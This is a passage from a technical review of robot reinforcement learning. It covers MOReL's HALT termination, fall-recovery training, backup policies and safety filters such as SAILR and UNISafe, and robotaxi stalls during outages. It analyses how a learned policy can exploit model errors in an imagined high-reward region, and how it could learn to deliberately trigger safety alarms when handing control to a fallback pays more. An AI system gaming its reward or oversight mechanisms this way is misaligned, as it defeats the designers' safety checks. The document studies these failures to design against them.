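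With the window, a robot that leaves the limits for 150 steps and then returns runs no risk of ending the episode, whereas under the random rule the same absence ends it 53% of the time. A robot that has really fallen faces that risk too, but it has no quicker way to resume earning reward.

Yang and colleagues also varied the probability of ending the episode and, at an earlier point in training, measured how closely each policy followed the recorded motions.

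| Chance of ending per step outside the limits | Average steps before ending | Body-position error (mm) | Joint-angle error (thousandths of a radian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No ending at a violation | 56.26 | 98.5 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 48.91 | 117.4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50.73 | 115.0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 52.48 | 116.6 |

When episodes never ended at a violation, body-position error rose by 15%, although joint-angle error was at its lowest. Yang and colleagues' observations suggest that the policy learned simpler, steadier motions instead of the difficult ones it was supposed to copy. DeepMimic's characters similarly mimed motions on the floor. A robot can neglect its task when failure is penalized too lightly, as it was here, or when an oversized halting penalty makes it too cautious.

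The table doesn't show which setting is best for recovery, since this test included no pushes. At a termination probability of 0.05 per step, a robot that needs 100 steps to stand would get that long only 0.6% of the time. Its tracking error could stay low even if it never learned to get up.

### Why time on the ground isn't always enough

In *KungfuAthleteBot*, Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating the effect of ending the episode when the robot falls. They trained a G1 to follow a five-minute Tai Chi sequence and to get up after falls. To create fallen poses, they switched off the simulated motors and let the robot drop.

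When episodes started from these poses and ended as soon as tracking was bad, each lasted one step, so the policy could not learn anything about getting up. Lei and colleagues then allowed three seconds of bad tracking, or 150 steps, before ending an episode. Episodes now lasted about 150 of a possible 500 steps, so the robot typically used the full three seconds without standing up.

The full method starts some episodes with the robot fallen and others from the Tai Chi sequence, and it adds rewards for recovering height and an upright posture. With these additions, episodes lasted the full 500 steps, and the policy followed the motion about as accurately as one trained only for tracking. Training took about 16,000 iterations instead of 2,500. It collapsed without the posture reward. When only the height reward was missing, the policy tracked part of the motion but didn't learn to recover.

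On the physical robot, the finished policy got up from face-down, face-up, sideways and twisted positions. Lei and colleagues report that successful recoveries took 0.69 seconds on average.

*ReLoco* (Fu, Hu et al., 2026) shows even more clearly that a policy can spend plenty of time in fallen states and learn very little from it. Half of the simulated robots started in poses taken from getting-up motions, ranging from flat on the ground to nearly upright. Sudden changes in speed of up to 5 meters per second knocked others over. The task reward already rewarded the robot for raising its torso.

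With that reward alone, the policy got up in none of 1,250 trials that began with the robot lying still. In a separate test with hard pushes, it got up and resumed its commanded motion in about 8% of trials. Both success rates rose to about 97% when Fu and colleagues added a reward for moving like the recorded examples. A second network provides this reward by learning to distinguish the policy's motion from the recordings. The policy without this reward walked more accurately, with a speed error of 0.07 meters per second compared with 0.13, so a walking test would not have revealed its failure to get up. Each version had one training run.

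Part of the difficulty is finding a movement that gets the robot up at all. Fu and colleagues helped by pulling the simulated robot's head upward while it was down, and they reduced the pull as the robot improved. With an initial pull of 400 newtons, the robot no longer needed help after about 1,900 iterations. Without any pull, it took about 16,900 iterations to get up more than 80% of the time, though its final success rate was only four percentage points lower.

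The finished policy also worked on a 64.5 kg robot. Of 47 kicks while the robot was standing, 34 knocked it down with the policy still running, and it got up every time. Five didn't knock it over, and the other eight triggered the hardware's own protection, which ended the trial.

Getting up is hard to discover because the right first move can take the robot further from standing. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, point out that the torso may have to tilt down for seconds before it can rise. A recovery loss that scores only the next step would discourage this. Their method first searches for any motion that gets the robot up, with few restrictions on speed or force. A second policy then learns to follow that motion slowed down eightfold, starting from thousands of lying poses.

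In *ROOF*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to get up from under obstacles such as tables and boards. The first stage of training ended episodes early under certain conditions, including when the robot was standing. Later stages removed these conditions so the robot could keep practicing after it stood up or failed an attempt. On hardware, it recovered in 95 of 150 attempts.

They didn't test this change on its own, but they did remove the reward for making room to stand and kept everything else the same. Without that reward, success under a simulated plate that the robot could move only by lifting fell from 88.5% to 18.9%. Episodes still continued after failed attempts, but the policy got little signal about which attempts had come closer to succeeding.

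### Which falls the robot practices

What a robot learns about recovery also depends on how its training episodes begin. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) separates two tasks. In one, the robot starts lying still on the ground and has to stand up. In the other, it starts near the onset of a fall, already moving, and has to soften the impact as well as recover.

A robot's actions during a fall affect how hard it hits the ground. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, compared active policies with one that cut all motor torque during a fall, and found that going limp produced the largest impacts. Ending the episode at the start of the fall would have hidden this difference.

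Xu and colleagues don't end training episodes when the robot hits the ground, because the task requires it to fall and get up again. They also don't end episodes when the robot departs from its reference poses, because they want it to explore between those poses. An episode ends early only when the body or a joint moves too fast. During training, they also switch the motors off for up to a second, so that the policy has to take over in the middle of a fall.

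Even a wide range of starting poses can leave out the ones a robot actually falls into. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains a recovery policy from randomized starting states meant to imitate another policy's failures. The paper notes that tests from these states measure recovery from situations the designer chose, while the other policy may fall into different ones. The designed starts were all face-up, but real failures could leave the robot face-down.

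Recovery practice can also improve skills other than recovering from falls. In *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) reset about 15% of their simulated robots to random unstable poses. These robots got an upward pull early in training and three seconds in which instability couldn't end the episode. Removing all three measures barely affected success on ordinary recorded motions (98.4% without them, 98.3% with them), but success on motions with a lot of ground contact, such as crawling and breakdancing, fell from 90.1% to 70.5%.

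Ma and colleagues removed the poses, the pull and the three-second window together, so their result can't separate the window's contribution from the others. Still, it shows that an ordinary test can easily miss what recovery training adds. MOReL's undisturbed benchmark runs have the same limitation.

### What this means for a learned model

A policy cannot practice getting up if every episode ends first, whether because of a fall or a gap in the data. The humanoid results therefore support the prediction that a policy trained with HALT will often lack a useful response in states where every action was unknown. They also show that such a policy can sometimes recover, especially if episodes end late enough to allow smaller corrections.

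These results don't show that removing HALT would fix the problem. The simulator computes the extra steps after a fall accurately, but MOReL's learned model could get them wrong in the unknown region, and the policy would learn to exploit the errors.

Stubborn's random ending illustrates the danger. Suppose the learned model contains an imaginary place in the unknown region where the robot earns 1 per step. In reality, it would earn −1 per step there. Let HALT cost 1 per step forever, for a total of −100 at γ = 0.99, and let each step in the unknown region lead to HALT with probability 0.005. The imaginary place is then worth

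$$V=1+0.99\,\big[0.995\,V+0.005\times(-100)\big]\approx 33.8$$

A safe gait that earns 0.3 per step is worth only 30, so training would send the robot to the imaginary region instead, where the real value is −100. An ordinary halt prevents this because it makes entering the region worth at most −98.

Raising the probability to 0.05 lowers the imaginary value to about −66, which is enough to keep the robot away. But then a robot that needs 100 steps to get up almost never gets to finish. A designer with an accurate simulator can choose the probability to suit the time a recovery takes. If the model is learned, the designer also has to choose the probability to limit the effect of the model's errors, and there may be no single value that does both.

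Recordings of robots falling and getting back up would ease this conflict, because HALT would no longer cut those recoveries short. A rule that ends episodes at every fall would still cut them short, so a designer who wants the robot to get up also has to remove that rule.

Even then, the policy might not learn to stand. Fu and colleagues' policy rarely got up when trained with only the task reward, even though the simulator was accurate and many episodes started with the robot already fallen. If a policy trained with MOReL stays down after a fall, the halt may be only one of the reasons. Separating the reasons would require a comparison like Stubborn's inside a learned model, with the same recordings and rewards in every condition. Nobody seems to have run one.

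## Can the deployed system be made to stop or hand over control?

A deployed system can stop or hand over control if the unknown-region detector keeps running alongside the policy and something acts on its alarms. But an alarm helps only if a safe response exists, and a halt in training doesn't ensure that one does.

MOReL returns the policy without the detector, but a designer could keep both. The system would then refuse any proposed action that the detector classifies as unknown.

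If a state still has known actions, the system could take one of those instead. Otherwise, it needs a fallback other than the trained policy.

If stopping the deployed system worked like entering HALT, a detector that always stopped it would make deployment roughly the same as the halfway process in the proof of Theorem 1.

### Stopping is an action

HALT takes one step, works from any state, has no aftermath and carries whatever penalty the designer chooses. A real stop takes time, and its consequences depend on the surroundings. A car traveling at 30 meters per second and braking at 6 meters per second squared needs 5 seconds and 75 meters to stop, and then it is standing in a traffic lane. A walking robot can't safely freeze in mid-stride, because its weight is already moving over the next foothold. Cutting its motors is even worse, since going limp produced the largest impacts in Xu and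 colleagues' fall experiments.

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

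*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the 829 Waymo cars in the area affected by the power cut stalled for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96% of these cases the car later drove on without anyone having to fetch it. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a car before more units could get in. The agency adds that the cars' effect is hard to separate from that of the power cut.

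It is reasonable for a single car to wait at a dark intersection for confirmation, but many cars doing it at once caused trouble. Suppose each request takes a person one minute. If 829 cars each ask once an hour, about 14 people are needed to keep up. If each car asks every ten minutes, about 83 are needed. Waymo declined to tell a city hearing how many cars it has per remote operator, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

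These cars had a rule for dark signals, so the case doesn't test a detector like MOReL's. But a fleet of robots that all used such a detector would have the same weakness, because one unfamiliar condition could trigger it in every robot at once.

Many vehicles stopping at once also caused trouble in Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reported that over a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze there on March 31, 2026, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions but no injuries.

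### SAILR: a backup in training and none in deployment

Instead of stopping, the system can hand control to a second policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses such a backup to keep an online learner safe while it trains. The method, SAILR, takes as input a set of unsafe states, such as a two-legged robot lying on the ground, and a backup policy μ. Q̄(s,a) estimates the chance of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup acts from then on, with later failures counting for less.

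When the learner proposes an action, SAILR compares its risk with that of letting the backup act immediately. The backup takes over if

$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta$$

If the backup would fail 2% of the time and the proposed action would raise that to 10%, the backup takes over for any threshold η below 0.08. If the backup is certain to fail, no action can raise the risk, so the learner keeps control.

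After a takeover, the real agent continues under the backup's control, but in the learner's data the proposed action earns −1 and leads to an absorbing state with a reward of 0 forever. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains on these altered data, and the agent is then deployed without the backup.

A single penalty of 1, though much smaller than MOReL's penalties, is enough to ensure that the best policy never triggers a takeover. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every state with a forbidden action also has an allowed one. A policy about to take a forbidden action can therefore switch to an allowed one, and do so again at every later step, for a total reward of at least 0 from then on instead of −1. MOReL's unknown region lacks this property because some states have no known action. Under MOReL, a policy may therefore get a higher return by collecting high rewards first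 and halting later, like the fast gait in the earlier example.

Wagener and colleagues prove two guarantees for the trained policy π̂ after the backup is gone. Let J be the return in the real environment, F the discounted chance of failure, and P(π*) the discounted chance that a comparison policy π* would trigger a takeover. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*)+\varepsilon$$

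$$F(\hat\pi)\le\bar Q(\mu)+\frac{\min\{\sigma+\eta,\,2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon$$

Here ε is how far training falls short of the best policy, Q̄(μ) is the backup's estimated risk from the starting state, and σ allows for risk estimates that are too optimistic. At γ = 0.99, if the comparison policy would trigger a takeover 1% of the time, SAILR may lose 2 points out of a possible 100, plus ε. If the backup fails 1% of the time and both σ and η are zero, the trained policy fails at most 1% of the time, plus ε.

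The last term, ε, can make the safety bound useless, since a policy whose return is one point below the best has ε = 1, which allows a failure chance of 100%. A more general version of the result divides ε by the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 100 instead of 1, the same shortfall would add only one percentage point to the allowed failure chance, and the first inequality would still hold as written.

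Both guarantees are useful only if the backup is safe from the starting state. It does not have to be safe everywhere, because each allowed action adds little or no risk beyond what the backup would have incurred. A designer who has only MOReL's recordings may not have such a backup.

SAILR also assumes that unsafe states are absorbing in the real environment, meaning the agent can't leave them and earns no more reward, whereas MOReL's unknown states are absorbing only in the model.

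Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated tasks. A point robot earned reward for circling fast but had to stay inside a region smaller than the circle, and its backup braked. A half-cheetah had to run while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. On the cheetah task, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than the comparison methods, and its return at deployment was similar to CPO's, a standard method for learning under constraints.

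One version's takeover rule used only the predicted height after the next step. This version had no violations in training, but its policies were consistently unsafe once the backup was removed. Wagener and colleagues think the rule sometimes left the learner with no allowed action. Versions that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe.

There is a good argument for keeping the backup if it can run in deployment, because the guarantee for the policy and backup together has no ε term and so holds however badly training went. Removing the backup makes sense mainly when it depends on something available only in training, such as a slow planner.

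### Leave No Trace: learning the backup

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a reset policy as a backup alongside the task policy. The reset policy earns reward for returning to states like the starting ones, such as standing upright. Before the task policy takes each action, the algorithm checks the reset policy's value for that action. If a successful return earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this value is the probability of getting back. When the value falls below a chosen minimum, the reset policy takes over, ideally before the robot reaches a state it can't leave.

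Irreversible states don't end the episode here. A simulated cheetah that jumps off a cliff stays at the bottom until the algorithm requests a "hard reset", which a person would have to perform on a real robot.

In a small grid world, raising the minimum from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of hard resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the method eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half as many hard resets, and a stricter minimum reduced hard resets by 33% with almost the same reward. The cheetah needed about a tenth as many hard resets as it did in ordinary training and received more reward.

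These figures count resets during learning, so they don't measure how a finished system would respond to a push. But the reset policy practices returning from wherever the task policy stops, which neither MOReL's policy nor SAILR's learner does.

Offline learning can't use the method directly. Eysenbach and colleagues concede that their method can't learn to avoid a dangerous state before visiting that state or a similar one. With only recordings, the reset policy would have to learn from recorded returns or a model's predictions, so it would have the same limits as recovery training.

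### Recent detectors with a fallback

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) comes close to running MOReL's detector in deployment. Its method, UNISafe, learns a model from recorded camera images and treats strong disagreement among an ensemble of networks as a failure, as it does a toppled block. It trains a fallback policy inside the model to avoid both kinds of failure. In deployment, the fallback takes over if the proposed action would lead to a state from which it might not be able to avoid failure. This can happen some distance before the system leaves the region covered by the data.

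In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions.

| Safety filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with the variance of the networks' predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

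The last row uses the measure most like MOReL's. It had the fewest failures, but it left so many runs unfinished that the robot succeeded less often than with no filter. Seo and colleagues think this happened because the measure doesn't distinguish random variation in the task from a lack of data. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbance occurs, so the results don't cover a robot pushed across the border.

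Detecting a failure is also easier than fixing it. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested takeovers on four simulated tasks with a robot policy whose weights stayed fixed. When the arm stalled, a monitor raised an alarm, and a small corrector network took over for 40 steps before handing control back. In 400 test runs without takeovers, the monitor flagged all 208 failures and 18% of the successes.

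Even so, takeovers clearly helped in only one task, hitting a block with a hammer, where they raised success by 13.5 percentage points. A script that moved the arm back to its pose from 120 steps earlier did about as well, raising success by 14.9 points. Pausing changed success by less than two points. A planner with full access to the simulator's state lowered success by about 15 points, so using a sophisticated backup can be worse than having no backup.

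Some of the corrector's apparent rescues were due to chance. In the hammer task, 63.5% of failed runs succeeded with the corrector, but 43.2% succeeded when Sheng and colleagues ran the policy again without it.

They give a simple rule for when takeovers are worth having. Let b be the policy's success rate alone, ρ the share of failures that takeovers turn into successes, and β the share of successes that they spoil. Takeovers raise the success rate if

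$$\frac{\rho}{\beta}>\frac{b}{1-b}$$

In the hammer task, the policy's success rate, b, was 54%, so takeovers had to rescue failures at more than 1.17 times the rate at which they spoiled successes. The actual ratio was 2.18. The required ratio rises with the policy's success rate, and for a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, it must exceed 19. The rule counts every failure equally, but a designer might accept several unfinished tasks to prevent one collision.

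*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a graduated response that first pauses the robot, then moves it slightly, and finally resets it to a safe state. The method raised success rates in environments with disturbances, including people interfering with the robot.

### False, missed and late alarms

False alarms add up quickly when a detector checks every step. A robot that picks 50 actions a second takes 180,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 means 18 interruptions an hour. UNISafe sets its threshold using recordings held back from training, which limits false alarms on similar data. This method doesn't limit missed alarms, because there are no examples of the unfamiliar situations.

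The threshold also has to be set correctly. In a simple driving test, Seo and colleagues detected 95% of unsafe states with their calibrated threshold, but only 43% after raising it by 0.3. Lowering it by 0.3 instead did less harm, reducing the share of safe states recognized as safe from 93% to 85%.

MOReL's detector would raise no alarm in the two cases described earlier: a wrong prediction on which its networks agree, and an upright robot on ice. Waymo's driverless cars have also failed to stop when they should have. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after they repeatedly drove into construction zones. The state called this "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

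A correct alarm can still come too late for a backup to recover. In the earlier model of a leaning robot, a backup using the motor's full correction can recover from any lean below 5. If a push takes the lean to 3 and the policy does nothing to correct it, the lean grows to 3.6, 4.32 and 5.18 over the next three steps, so the backup has to take over within two steps, or 0.04 seconds.

Many monitors aren't designed to predict failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes its monitor, Sentinel, as detecting failures as they occur rather than predicting them. That may be soon enough for an arm that has stalled over a table, but a falling robot needs an earlier warning.

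### What a person taking over would need

No person can react in 0.04 seconds, so an automatic fallback would have to bring the machine to a state where it can wait safely before a person could take over. For a robot arm, that may mean backing away from the object, though Sheng and colleagues warn that a badly timed retreat could cause a collision on real hardware.

The person also needs to know what is wrong. MOReL's detector produces a single number, which doesn't distinguish a failing motor from an unusual floor. It would help to know what task the machine was performing, what its sensors have detected, and which actions are still safe.

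People also need a way to take control. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals with a stopped robotaxi, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control to the firefighters. During the power cut, emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a remote operator can't help a car without a connection.

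A Waymo director says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars don't need to request human help at traffic lights that have lost power.

### Training for a handover

If the fallback will stay in place after deployment, HALT describes what happens to the policy more accurately, because the policy's part in the run ends at the alarm. The designer could then set the value of HALT to the return that the fallback earns from that point on.

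But this could teach the policy to trigger alarms. Suppose the fallback receives an average total reward of 40 after a takeover, while the policy's best safe gait receives 30. Training would then favor an unfamiliar action that triggers the takeover immediately. SAILR prevents this by excluding the backup's reward from the learner's total and penalizing the learner for the takeover. MOReL's penalty would also prevent it if the penalty is large enough.
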